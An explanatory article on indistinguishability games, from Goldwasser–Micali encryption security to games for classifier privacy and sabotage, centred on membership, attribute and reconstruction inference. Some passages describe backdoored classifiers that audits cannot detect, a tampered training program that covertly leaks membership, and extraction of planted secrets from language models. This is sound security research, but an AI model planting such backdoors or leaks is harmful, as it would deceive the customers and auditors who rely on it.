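# Indistinguishability games for classifier security: the adversary's advantage over a guess of one half

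## What does the encryption guessing game promise?

An indistinguishability game is a thought experiment that cryptographers use to define secrecy. A challenger secretly flips a coin, acts in one of two ways depending on the result, and gives the outcome to an adversary, an algorithm that tries to work out how the coin fell. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the adversary is judged by how far its success rate exceeds one half. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) based a definition of secure encryption on this idea in *Probabilistic Encryption*, and most later definitions of secrecy descend from it. Machine learning researchers have since borrowed the game, along with its vocabulary and proof methods, to study classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs or emails into classes. In that work, the hidden result can represent something other than a message.

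### The game, step by step

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.

1. The challenger generates the two keys and gives the public one to the adversary.
2. The adversary encrypts whatever it likes, as often as its running time allows.
3. The adversary names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a bit b, encrypts the message m_b and hands over the ciphertext.
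5. The adversary computes some more and outputs a guess at b. It wins if the guess is right.

Cryptographers call this the chosen-plaintext game because the adversary sees encryptions of messages it chose. When the sender and receiver share a secret key, the challenger instead encrypts messages at the adversary's request. The two messages must be the same length because a ciphertext usually shows roughly how long its message is.

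The game lets the adversary pick both messages, though few real eavesdroppers can, because a scheme that is secure for the worst pair is secure for every pair. Real messages also often come from a very short list. Keeler and Smyth (2026) give an example in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting. If encryption always turned the same vote into the same ciphertext, an observer could encrypt each candidate's name and compare the results with the posted ballots.

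The same comparison defeats every deterministic scheme. Textbook RSA, for example, turns a message m into the remainder of m^s on division by n, where s and n are public. The adversary names the messages 2 and 3, encrypts 2 itself, and checks whether the result equals the ciphertext it received. This check is always right, because the receiver could not decrypt reliably if two messages shared a ciphertext. The adversary therefore has advantage 1, however long the key is.

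Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, with many possible ciphertexts for each message. Their scheme encrypts each bit separately. The receiver multiplies two large secret primes to get n, then publishes n and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with n and sends x² modulo n. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks x the same way and sends y·x² modulo n, which is never a square modulo n. With the toy values n = 21 and y = 5, the possible encryptions of 0 are 1, 4 and 16, and those of 1 are 5, 17 and 20. A receiver who knows that 21 is 3 times 7 divides the ciphertext by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to distinguish the two kinds of number without the factors.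 The adversary can still encrypt m₀ as often as it likes, but its ciphertexts have practically no chance of matching the challenger's. Ciphertexts are much longer than messages, because each bit becomes a number as long as n.

### Advantage, and how small is small enough

If the adversary guesses right with probability p, its *advantage* is 2p − 1, which is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. An adversary that is wrong more often than right has a negative advantage, but reversing its answers makes the advantage positive, so cryptographers usually ignore the sign.

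The same quantity turns up in the literature in other forms. Some authors use p − ½, which is half as large. Others treat the adversary as a detector that outputs 1 or 0. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, set this up in general: two experiments, the same adversary in both, a challenger who behaves differently. Let a₁ be the probability that the adversary outputs 1 when b is 1, and a₀ the probability that it outputs 1 when b is 0. The advantage is then the gap a₁ − a₀, which is also how Goldwasser and Micali measured distinguishing. Because b is a fair coin,

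p = ½·a₁ + ½·(1 − a₀) = ½ + ½·(a₁ − a₀),

and therefore 2p − 1 = a₁ − a₀. A detector that outputs 1 on 70% of the encryptions of m₁ and on 50% of the encryptions of m₀ guesses right 60% of the time. That is 0.1 above one half, and an advantage of 0.2. In a proof the factor of two is irrelevant. With measured figures it matters a great deal, because an "advantage of 0.1" in one paper can be an advantage of 0.2 in another.

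Encryption can hold every adversary's advantage to exactly zero, but Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that this requires a secret key that is as long as the message and never reused. Practical encryption has short keys, and an adversary with enough time can try all of them. The usual definition therefore includes two concessions, both expressed in terms of a *security parameter*, written κ. This is a number, such as the key length, that the designer can raise to make attacks harder.

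The definition considers only *efficient* adversaries, those whose running time stays below some polynomial in κ, such as κ² or 5κ¹⁰. Goldwasser and Micali, among others, limit the size of the adversary's circuits instead. The definition allows a *negligible* advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as κ grows. Keeler and Smyth give 2^(−κ) and κ^(−log κ) as examples. The function 1/κ¹⁰ is not negligible, even though it soon becomes small.

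The two concessions are compatible because an efficient adversary can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a polynomial multiplied by a negligible function is still negligible. At κ = 128, the value of 2^(−κ) is about 3 in 10³⁹, so a billion billion attempts at an attack with that chance of success would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²¹. Strictly, "negligible" describes a function of κ rather than a single number, so an advantage that stays at one in a million however large the designer makes κ is not negligible.

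### What unlimited computing power would change

Let P and Q be the probability distributions of everything the adversary sees when b is 0 and when b is 1. The largest advantage an adversary with unlimited computing time can achieve is the *total variation distance* between P and Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, or equivalently half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible observations x. Any fixed way of guessing amounts to choosing an event, the set of observations on which the adversary outputs 1, and random choices only average over such events, so no advantage can exceed the distance. An unlimited adversary reaches it by outputting 1 on exactly those observations that are more likely under Q than under P. For one toss of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1, and the best possible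 guesser is right 55% of the time.

In the toy scheme, the encryptions of 0 are 1, 4 and 16, and the encryptions of 1 are 5, 17 and 20. The lists do not overlap, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The distance is also 1, at every key length, for any public-key scheme whose decryption never errs, because one ciphertext cannot belong to two messages. An adversary with unlimited running time therefore always wins, and such a scheme can meet the definition only because the definition limits running time.

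Exhaustive key search shows the same thing for ciphers with a shared secret key. DES, an old American standard, has 56-bit keys and works on 64-bit blocks. Suppose an adversary has to tell a DES box with an unknown key from a box that scrambles blocks by a random rule. It asks for the encryption of a block of zeros and then tries all 2⁵⁶ keys on that block. If the box contains DES, some key always fits. If the rule is random, the chance that any key fits is at most 2⁵⁶/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 256. The adversary's advantage is therefore at least 0.996. The attack takes 2⁵⁶ trial encryptions, and each additional key bit would double that number.

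A small total variation distance is a stronger guarantee than a limit on efficient adversaries alone, because it limits every adversary. If the distance is large, an efficient adversary may or may not be able to tell the two distributions apart.

### From guessing a bit to learning nothing

Goldwasser and Micali started from a broader worry than whether an adversary can tell two messages apart. They were concerned that a cipher can be hard to undo and still reveal part of the message. They pointed to a protocol for playing cards over the telephone, in which Richard Lipton had found that one bit of information about the hidden cards was easy to compute. A cleaner example from number theory is that, for a suitable large prime p and base g, finding x from g^x modulo p appears to be very hard, yet anyone can quickly find out whether x is even.

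*Semantic security* compares what an adversary can do with and without the ciphertext. Someone draws a message at random from a distribution that the adversary knows, and the adversary has to guess some fact about it, such as a particular bit, the suit of a card, or any other function f of the message. Without the ciphertext, the adversary's best plan is to name the most probable value every time. Then the adversary gets the ciphertext, and may even choose f after seeing the public key. The scheme is semantically secure if the ciphertext raises the adversary's chance of being right by no more than a negligible amount.

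Semantic security means that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, the eavesdropper could have worked out without it. This promise is relative to what the adversary already knew. If nine in ten messages on a line are "yes", an adversary who always guesses "yes" is right 90% of the time. No encryption can prevent that, but under semantic security the ciphertext does not help the adversary do better. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* include an exercise with a faulty definition, which requires the chance of computing a fact about the message to be negligible. No encryption scheme can meet this definition, because a coin flip guesses any yes-or-no fact correctly half the time.

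Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme which is secure in the guessing game is semantically secure. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) proved that the two definitions are equivalent to each other and to a third, by Andrew Yao, that looked quite different. They took this agreement as evidence that cryptographers had found the right formalisation, and it is the main reason for trusting such an odd-looking game. The game is also easy to state and to use in proofs.

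However, the promise covers only an adversary who listens. In the toy scheme, someone who intercepts the ciphertext 4, an encryption of 0, can flip the bit without learning it by multiplying the ciphertext by the public number 5 and passing on 20, an encryption of 1. Cryptographers therefore also use a stronger game, the chosen-ciphertext game, in which the adversary may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it has to judge. Against Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the adversary wins this game with advantage 1 by multiplying the challenge by y, asking for the decryption of the result, and reversing the answer.

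### Reductions and hybrids

*GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof that links the two definitions. Suppose an algorithm, the predictor, sees a ciphertext and guesses f of the message with a probability ε above the best blind guess. A player can use the predictor in the guessing game. The player draws m₀ and m₁ independently from the message distribution, receives the ciphertext of one of them, runs the predictor on it, and compares the answer with f(m₀) and f(m₁). If the answer matches exactly one of these values, the player names the corresponding message. Otherwise the player flips a coin.

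The predictor's answer matches the encrypted message with probability at least ε above that of a blind guess. It matches the other message no more often than a blind guess would, because that message had no influence on the ciphertext. The player's success rate is one half plus half the difference between those two probabilities, so at least ½ + ε/2, which is an advantage of ε. If no efficient player has more than a negligible advantage, no efficient predictor can exist. The converse follows by taking the message to be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability and f to indicate which of the two it is.

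To achieve this brevity, Dodis and Ruhl required that an efficient algorithm be able to check the value of f, whereas the 1984 definition allowed any function. They defended the restriction by asking what use a guess is to an adversary who cannot verify it.

An argument of this kind, called a *reduction*, shows how to turn any successful attacker into a solver of some other problem. Cryptographers need reductions because a security proof has to rule out every adversary, including those nobody has thought of yet (Gagliardoni, 2017, *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives*). Testing a scheme against known attacks cannot do that. The chain of reductions usually ends at a mathematical problem that specialists have failed to solve efficiently. For the 1984 scheme, the problem is telling squares from non-squares without knowing the factors of n. Nobody has proved such a problem hard, and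 a proof would settle the P versus NP question, the best-known open problem in computer science. The promise is therefore that the encryption is safe if the problem is as hard as it seems.

The assumption about squares concerns a single bit, but messages have many. To get from one bit to whole messages, Goldwasser and Micali used what they called a sampling walk, an early example of what is now called the *hybrid argument*. Suppose an adversary tells encryptions of two 1,000-bit messages apart with advantage 0.1. We can change one message into the other one bit at a time, encrypting the message many times at each stage to estimate how often the adversary outputs 1. This frequency differs by 0.1 between the two original messages. There are at most 1,000 steps, so at least one step must change the frequency by 0.0001 or more.

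The messages on either side of that step differ in one bit. To test whether a number z is a square, we can put z in place of the encryption of that bit, encrypt the other bits honestly, and run the adversary on the result. The adversary's output depends enough on whether z is a square to give a guess that is slightly better than chance. We assumed that no efficient algorithm can make such a guess, so no efficient adversary can have the advantage of 0.1.

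In general, one constructs a chain of distributions H₀, H₁, …, H_t, where H₀ is what the adversary sees in one case, H_t is what it sees in the other, and each distribution differs from the one before by a change small enough to analyse. The advantage between the ends is at most the sum of the advantages between neighbours. If the advantage at each of a million steps is at most 2^(−80), the advantage between the ends is less than 2^(−60). The number of steps must stay polynomial in κ, because exponentially many negligible advantages could add up to a large one.

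### Guessing games and search games

Some security properties don't involve a hidden bit. A digital signature, for example, is a string that only the holder of a private key should be able to produce and that anyone can check with a public key. In the usual game, the adversary gets the public key, asks for signatures on as many messages as it likes, and then has to output a valid signature on a message it never asked about. Keeler and Smyth call this kind of game a reachability game, because the adversary wins by reaching a forbidden state. "Search game" is a plainer name, since the adversary has to produce an object that passes a check. A random string has practically no chance of passing.

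Gagliardoni defines both kinds of hardness for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo. An efficient adversary can find an input that gives a stated output with at most negligible probability, and can guess one well-hidden bit of the input with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount. Succeeding half the time is therefore no better than chance in the bit-guessing game, but it breaks the function in the search game. The success probability p itself measures the attack in a search game, because rescaling it to 2p − 1 would give a score of zero to a forger who succeeds half the time.

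Another difference is that a forger who holds the public key can test candidate signatures until one passes and then submit it, while an adversary in the guessing game has no way to test a guess. Security in one kind of game also doesn't guarantee security in the other. For example, given g^x modulo a prime, finding all of x seems infeasible, but finding one bit of it is easy.

### What a classifier is

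A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Here it is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm takes a collection of labelled records, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Training normally involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the records, so the same records can produce many different classifiers, some more likely than others.

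Test accuracy is the share of correct answers a classifier gives on records that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered within stated limits so that the classifier gets it wrong, for example by changing each pixel of a photograph by a barely visible amount. Because test accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, a classifier can have high test accuracy and still fail on many adversarial examples.

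An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, which may be labels alone or labels with a probability for each class. A white-box attacker has the full description of the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore run it privately as often as time allows and calculate how each small change to an input or a weight would change the output.

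## What takes the place of the messages, the key and the security parameter?

A game about a classifier needs a counterpart to the ciphertext, something the adversary sees that depends on a hidden bit. In privacy games, this is the trained classifier. The training algorithm corresponds to encryption because it takes in private records, makes random choices and produces an object that other people can use. The two messages become two possible versions of the training data.

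In games about sabotage, the coin may decide whether the classifier contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the output by slightly changing the input. It may instead decide whether an input is natural or was crafted to cause a mistake.

| What the hidden bit decides | Who plays the adversary and guesses | What the guesser sees | Who benefits if the guesser does no better than chance |
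|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two messages the sender encrypted | An eavesdropper | The ciphertext and the public key | Sender and receiver |
| Whether a record was in or out of the training set | An attacker curious about one person or record | The record, and the classifier or its answers | The people in the data |
| Whether training used one training set or another | An attacker curious about the data as a whole | The classifier or its answers, and a description of both options | The owner of the data |
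| Whether a classifier is clean or backdoored | The defender, such as a customer or auditor | The classifier, often with its weights | Whoever planted the backdoor |
| Whether an input is natural or crafted | The defender who runs the classifier | The input | Whoever crafted the input |

When the defender does the guessing, a low advantage is bad for the user. A proof that no efficient adversary could tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one would have the same form as a proof about encryption, but it would protect the attacker, because it would mean that no efficient audit could find the backdoor.

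Decryption has no counterpart in the table. Only someone with the key can use a ciphertext, but a classifier is meant to be useful to everyone who can query it, including the adversary.

### How to write a game for a training pipeline

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the games researchers had written about leaks of training data. They found that games for the same attack often differed in small details that could change the results substantially, so they broke the games down into parts. In one of their examples, an attacker wants to know where a malware detector's training data came from, perhaps because the owner collected it in a particular testing environment.

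1. The author of the game fixes a training algorithm, a number n of records, and two distributions of records, D₀ and D₁, one for each possible environment.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b and draws n records at random from D_b.
3. The challenger trains a classifier on these records.
4. The adversary receives the classifier, the training algorithm, n, and both distributions.
5. The adversary guesses b.

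The coin, the records and the random choices inside training are sampled afresh each time. Everything else is fixed, and the adversary knows it.

Other games change who picks the data, which changes what the advantage measures. If the challenger draws the record in question at random, the advantage measures the risk to an average record, and unusual records may be at much higher risk. If the author of the game names a record beforehand, the advantage measures the risk to that record. If the adversary picks it, the advantage measures the worst case. The encryption game is a worst-case game, because the adversary picks both messages. The most similar classifier game lets the adversary choose all the training data except one record, and the two candidates for that record. That game underlies differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one record can affect the outcome of training.

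The definition of a game also specifies how much of the classifier the adversary sees. With black-box access, the challenger answers queries and can stop after a set number. With white-box access, the challenger hands over the weights. Many cases fall in between, such as an adversary that knows which public model the owner started from. Many games also give the adversary the data distribution, which lets it train its own classifiers for comparison.

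Most of the games that Salem and colleagues collected do not limit the adversary's computing time. The best possible advantage is then the total variation distance between the distributions of what the adversary sees in the two cases, and proving a bound on it does not require assuming that some mathematical problem is hard.

The hidden fact may also be something other than a fair coin flip, such as one of eight blood types. Salem and colleagues therefore define advantage as (p − G)/(1 − G), where p is the adversary's success rate and G is the success rate of an adversary who never sees the classifier. If the most common value covers 30% of people, G is 0.3, and an adversary who is right 65% of the time has an advantage of 0.35/0.7, or 0.5. For a fair coin, G is one half and the formula gives the usual 2p − 1.

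### A fixed object has no parameter to raise

A cryptographer who worries about an attack can lengthen the key, usually with little extra computation. The owner of a deployed classifier has no comparable number to increase. Enlarging the network or the training set would produce a different classifier, and no general theorem shows that attacks get rapidly harder as either grows. "Negligible" therefore has no meaning for a single classifier. "Efficient" has no meaning either, because any attack on one fixed classifier takes some fixed number of steps.

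Differential privacy has an adjustable number, ε. Smaller values give more privacy but reduce accuracy. The US Census Bureau set ε to 19.61 for the 2020 census, and *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) traces much of the controversy that followed to that choice.

Practical ciphers such as DES often have a fixed size too. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) handled them with *concrete security*, which replaces "efficient" and "negligible" with explicit numbers. They define a scheme's security as a function that gives the largest advantage any adversary can reach with a given running time, number of queries and amount of ciphertext. They count queries separately from running time because an attacker usually finds it harder to obtain genuine encryptions than to do more computation. The same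 is true of a classifier behind an online interface, whose owner can cap queries.

Their result for cipher block chaining, a popular way of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, shows what such a bound looks like. For n blocks of l bits each, the adversary's advantage is at most

2ε′ + n(n − 1)/2^l,

where ε′ is the best advantage, with comparable resources, at telling the block cipher itself from a random rearrangement of blocks. With DES, l is 64. After a million blocks, or 8 megabytes, the second term is about 5 in 100 million. After 4.3 billion blocks, or 34 gigabytes, it reaches 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. Bellare and colleagues also found attacks that match the bound up to a constant factor, so the weakness is real.

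A concrete claim about a classifier would likewise be that no attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage above ε. Reductions then also need explicit constants, which Salem and colleagues include in theirs. One of their reductions concerns an attacker who knows everything in a training record except one attribute with m possible values. It turns any method that detects whether records were in the training set with advantage A into a method that infers the attribute with advantage A/m. If m is 100, the reduction is valid but almost useless, because a proof that nobody can infer the attribute with an advantage above 0.01 is compatible with perfect detection of membership.

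But concrete numbers aren't enough when the weights are public. DES is a fixed algorithm, but its users draw fresh secret keys, which no attacker can know in advance. A hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short string, usually has no key. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, discusses the problem this causes. Engineers want collisions, pairs of different files with the same hash, to be infeasible to find. But there are more files than hashes, so collisions exist, and a very short program can print one. An efficient attacker therefore always exists, even if nobody knows how to write it down.

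A published classifier has the same problem as the hash function. If it has even one adversarial example, a program that prints that example is a fast and successful attacker. Guessing games have this problem too. Salem and colleagues warn that if the fixed parts of a game determine the right answer, some adversary has that answer built in.

One remedy is to make the claim about the training algorithm, which makes fresh random choices after the adversary is chosen. The guarantee then covers the process that produced the classifier, and the deployed classifier is a single draw from that process. A game can also choose the input to be attacked at random, so that an adversary gains little from one stored example. Rogaway's remedy is to state a theorem as an explicit recipe that turns any collision-finder into an attack on something else. The program that prints a collision still exists, but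 nobody can apply the recipe to it without first finding that program.

### What is secret, and which problem is hard?

When the weights are public, the training records and the random choices made in training can still be secret, and games about privacy rely on this. A defender who wants an ordinary classifier to resist adversarial examples has no secret once the weights are public.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons why keeping the weights secret helps less than one might expect. First, an insider may leak the weights, or someone may extract them from a device that runs the classifier. Second, an attacker can send well-chosen queries, train a substitute on the answers, and look for adversarial examples against it. Different classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so many of these examples also fool the original.

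Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to give the defender something like a key. Their system trains many two-way classifiers, each on a random assignment of the classes to two sides. One assignment might put cats and lorries on one side and dogs and ships on the other. Each class thus has its own hidden pattern of sides across the classifiers. To label an image, the system collects the classifiers' answers and picks the class with the closest pattern, or declines to answer if none is close enough. An attacker who does not know the assignments has to push many hidden classifiers at once towards another class's pattern.

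Shi and colleagues proved a reduction with explicit numbers. Their formula applies, for example, to a system that has 1,000 two-way classifiers and answers only if fewer than 10% of them disagree with the closest pattern. An attack that fools this system more than 1% of the time would, with high probability, yield a change to the image that fools a single randomly assigned classifier more than 70% of the time. They assume that every change to the image fails to fool such classifiers at a rate that does not become negligible as the number of classes grows.

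The number of classes therefore acts as a security parameter, but the task sets it, so the designer cannot freely raise it. Shi and colleagues tested the assumption with two known attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with only ten classes. Their proof also requires the attacker to choose all its queries before seeing any answers, although their experiments tested ten rounds of queries. An attacker who had the weights could run each two-way classifier separately on ordinary photographs and work out the hidden assignments.

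The assumption that Shi and colleagues make differs from those that support encryption. Judson and Feigenbaum call an assumption separable if its truth does not depend on any particular application. The hardness of a number-theoretic problem, for example, does not depend on who encrypts what, so specialists can study the problem in isolation for decades. Shi and colleagues' assumption is easier to test than the security of their whole system, but its truth depends on the training method and the photographs. Most privacy games involve no hard problem, and any guarantee has to come from randomness in training.

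### Papernot's comparison with cryptography

Papernot, then at Google Brain, argued in an October 2018 keynote that cryptography made rapid progress once researchers had formally defined the security game, including what the adversary can do and wants to achieve. His example was version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, which had benefited from formal analysis and provable guarantees. Since much of machine learning is also mathematical, he asked whether it might be easier to specify formally than ordinary software. His main doubt was that researchers lacked precise bounds on how a classifier's training performance carries over to new inputs.

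He regarded differential privacy as the model to follow because it has an exact definition and makes no assumptions about the adversary. He could state the goal of security only informally, as a system that solves the task it was built for and does nothing else. He left three questions open for anyone who wanted a similar framework for security.

- Should a guarantee concern the training data, the training algorithm, or both?
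- Should one framework cover both adversaries who interfere with training and those who attack the finished classifier?
- How can definitions avoid depending on one kind of data, as limits on changes to pixels do?

Later work partly answers these questions. The games in Salem and colleagues' collection specify both the algorithm and how the data are chosen, though only for privacy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of adversary in a single game, with switches that let the adversary tamper with training data, see the model or alter the material that accompanies a query. The adversary wins if the output is invalid. A separate rule excludes trivial wins, such as teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

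To avoid depending on one kind of data, Villa and colleagues leave it to each application to define which outputs count as valid. They state that no program can implement this definition in general, so a challenger could not run the game and decide who won. They measure the adversary's advantage against the rate of invalid outputs without an attack, rather than one half. If that rate is 5% and an attacker raises it to 60%, the advantage is 0.55. They call a system secure if no polynomial-time adversary exceeds a stated advantage ε. This replaces "negligible" with a number, but the definition doesn't include a security parameter in which the adversary's running time should be polynomial.

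## Can an attacker tell whether a record was used in training?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a classifier's training set. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a classifier only on patients with a certain infection, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns that the neighbour had the infection.

### The membership experiment

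*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the version of the game that most later work starts from. The game has a distribution D of labelled records, a training algorithm and a training set size n.

1. The challenger draws n records independently from D to form the training set S, and trains a classifier on S.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
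3. If b is 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b is 1, it draws a new record z from D.
4. The adversary receives z, the classifier, n and D, and guesses b.

The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the adversary calls members, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it calls members. With p again the chance of a right guess, the advantage is the gap between these two rates:

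2p − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate.

An adversary who calls every record a member has a rate of 1 on both counts and an advantage of 0.

In step 3, the new record comes from the whole of D, so it may already be in S. Some authors rule this out, which causes a problem that Salem and colleagues illustrate with a lopsided distribution. Suppose half of all records are blank forms and the rest are all rare. A training set of 20 records almost certainly contains a blank form. If non-members had to lie outside S, they would almost never be blank, while half of the members would be. An adversary could say "member" whenever it saw a blank form and have an advantage of almost 0.5 without looking at the classifier. In Yeom and colleagues' version, z has the same distribution whichever way the coin falls, so any advantage has to come from the classifier. However, the highest possible advantage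 is then slightly below 1, because the adversary gets no credit for recognising a "non-member" that is in S by chance.

### An attack that needs one query

Classifiers usually do better on their training records than on new ones. When the difference is large, the classifier is said to *overfit*. An attacker can exploit this by submitting the record and answering "member" if the classifier gets it right and "non-member" if it gets it wrong. The true positive rate of this attack is the training accuracy, and its false positive rate is the test accuracy, so

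advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy.

With 99% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, the advantage is 0.09. The attacker is right about 99% of members and 10% of non-members, so 54.5% of its guesses are correct overall. Its "non-member" answers are right ten times out of eleven, but its "member" answers are weak evidence because nine in ten non-members get that answer too.

A large gap in accuracy therefore always means that the classifier leaks membership. A classifier with a small gap can still leak it, because this attack ignores how confident the classifier is. Suppose a classifier labels every record correctly, but gives the right class a probability of 99.9% for members and 90% for non-members. The gap is zero, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can always tell whether a record is a member.

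Yeom and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on image classifiers. It compares the classifier's loss on a record with the average loss during training, which developers often publish. The loss is a number that is small when the classifier gives the right class a high probability. The attack found over 99% of members. Its reported precision implies advantages of about 0.02 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph. An earlier attack by Shokri and colleagues was somewhat more precise, but the attacker had to train hundreds of imitation classifiers, known as shadow models, to learn how members differ from non-members.

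A classifier can also leak membership with hardly any overfitting. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training program that shares secret keys with an attacker. For every training record, the program uses the keys to compute a few random-looking inputs and labels, which it also trains on. To test a record, the attacker computes the same inputs and checks whether the classifier returns the expected labels. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member passes by luck about once in 1,000 times. Other users notice nothing because they submit ordinary images.

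On MNIST, with a large enough network, training and test accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9. The sabotage lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Training software that hasn't been tampered with does not plant such records, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much ordinary classifiers leak. But it shows that a customer who gets training software from somebody else cannot rule out a leak by comparing training and test accuracy.

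### Whose risk does the advantage measure?

Yeom and colleagues' challenger redraws everything in each round. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) compared this game with others in which some of the draws stay fixed, and showed that each game measures a different kind of leakage.

| What stays fixed from round to round | What the challenger draws afresh | What the advantage measures |
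|---|---|---|
| Only the training algorithm, n and D | The training set, the random choices in training, and the record | How much the algorithm leaks on average |
| The training set and the classifier | The record | How much one released classifier leaks about its training records on average |
| The record | The other training records and the random choices in training | The risk to one record, averaged over the data it might join |
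| The record and all the other training records | The random choices in training | The risk to one record in one particular training set |

When the record is fixed, the challenger trains one classifier with it and one without it, and the coin flip determines which one the adversary gets.

A company that wants to audit a classifier it has already released will naturally use the game that fixes the classifier, which also fixes the training set. Because some adversary has that set built in, the game is useful only for scoring particular attacks. Someone deciding whether to contribute a medical record needs the game that fixes the record.

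The choice of game also affects what researchers conclude about the causes of leakage. Some blame overfitting, and others blame classifiers memorising hard examples. Ye and colleagues argue that both happen and that different attacks detect them. An attack that uses one threshold for all records detects what most members of most training sets have in common, so its success increases with overfitting. An attack that sets a threshold for each record can find individual records that the classifier has memorised.

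The game behind differential privacy is the closest match to the encryption game. The adversary picks n − 1 training records and two candidates for the last one, so both possible training sets have n records, just as both messages in the encryption game have the same length.

Deterministic training fails here for the same reason deterministic encryption does. If training uses no randomness, the adversary can train a classifier on each set and check which one matches the classifier it received. It wins every time unless the two classifiers are identical.

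### Attributes, whole records and populations

In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows part of a record and wants the rest. In Yeom and colleagues' example, which uses data on 4,819 patients, a program predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, weight, other medicines and variants of two genes. The attacker knows the patient's actual dose and everything else in the patient's record except one of the gene variants. The attacker runs the program with each possible variant and picks the one that best explains the actual dose, allowing for how common each variant is.

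It is difficult to choose a baseline for the attacker's success. Suppose 70% of people have the common variant, and the attacker is right about 85% of patients in the training set and 80% of patients outside it. Someone without the program could be right 70% of the time by always naming the common variant. If p is the attacker's success rate on the training set and G is this 70% baseline, the attacker's advantage is (p − G)/(1 − G) = 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. Yeom and colleagues instead subtract the success rate on patients outside the training set from p, which gives 0.05.

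They prefer the smaller figure because a program that has learned a real link between genes and doses lets people draw conclusions about everybody, so a patient in the training set is no more exposed than one who stayed out of it. Salem and colleagues note that an owner who cares about the privacy of the whole population would use a different game, in which the target always comes from that population. People disagree about whether success in that game counts as a breach of privacy.

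An attacker can raise its score on Yeom and colleagues' measure by deliberately answering wrongly whenever it suspects that the patient's record was not used in training. Yeom and colleagues accept this odd feature because doing so requires recognising which records were used, which is also a leak.

Their choice also affects when an attack counts as successful. If a gene has no effect on the predicted dose, the attacker learns nothing by trying out variants. If the effect is very large, the attacker can work out the variant for anyone, in or out of the training set, so the advantage is again close to zero. The advantage is highest when the effect is moderate. On the warfarin data, the attack had a clear advantage, which grew with overfitting but stayed below that of membership inference. On Netflix film ratings, no attack could reliably infer whether a user had rated a particular film.

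Baselines also matter for membership when the odds are uneven. If only one candidate in ten is a member, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time. The one-query attack, with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 90%, would be right only 18.9% of the time, although those rates have not changed. Salem and colleagues point out that a limit on the advantage at even odds also limits the rescaled advantage at any other odds, so even odds are a cautious choice. When a good baseline is hard to work out, they suggest changing the game so that the adversary chooses between two equally likely values.

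*Reconstruction* means producing a whole training record or a close approximation of one. In a game by Balle and colleagues, the adversary knows every training record except one, which the challenger draws from a known distribution. The adversary wins if its answer is within a stated error of the missing record. This is a search game, so the baseline is the success rate of the best single guess made without the model. Carlini and colleagues tested language models, programs that predict text, by planting sentences such as "the PIN is" followed by four random digits in the training text. A blind guess is right once in 10,000 times, so an attacker who recovered the digits 5% of the time would succeed 500 times as often as chance.

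In *distribution inference*, the attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, as in the earlier example of the malware detector and its testing environment. In one variant, the attacker knows what kind of data a person tends to produce, but has none of the actual files, and tries to tell whether that person's data was used in training.

### Which guarantees carry over?

Salem and colleagues compared five of these games: membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction, distribution inference, and the game in which the adversary chooses the training data. For every pair, they either proved by reduction that security in one game guarantees security in the other, or gave a counterexample.

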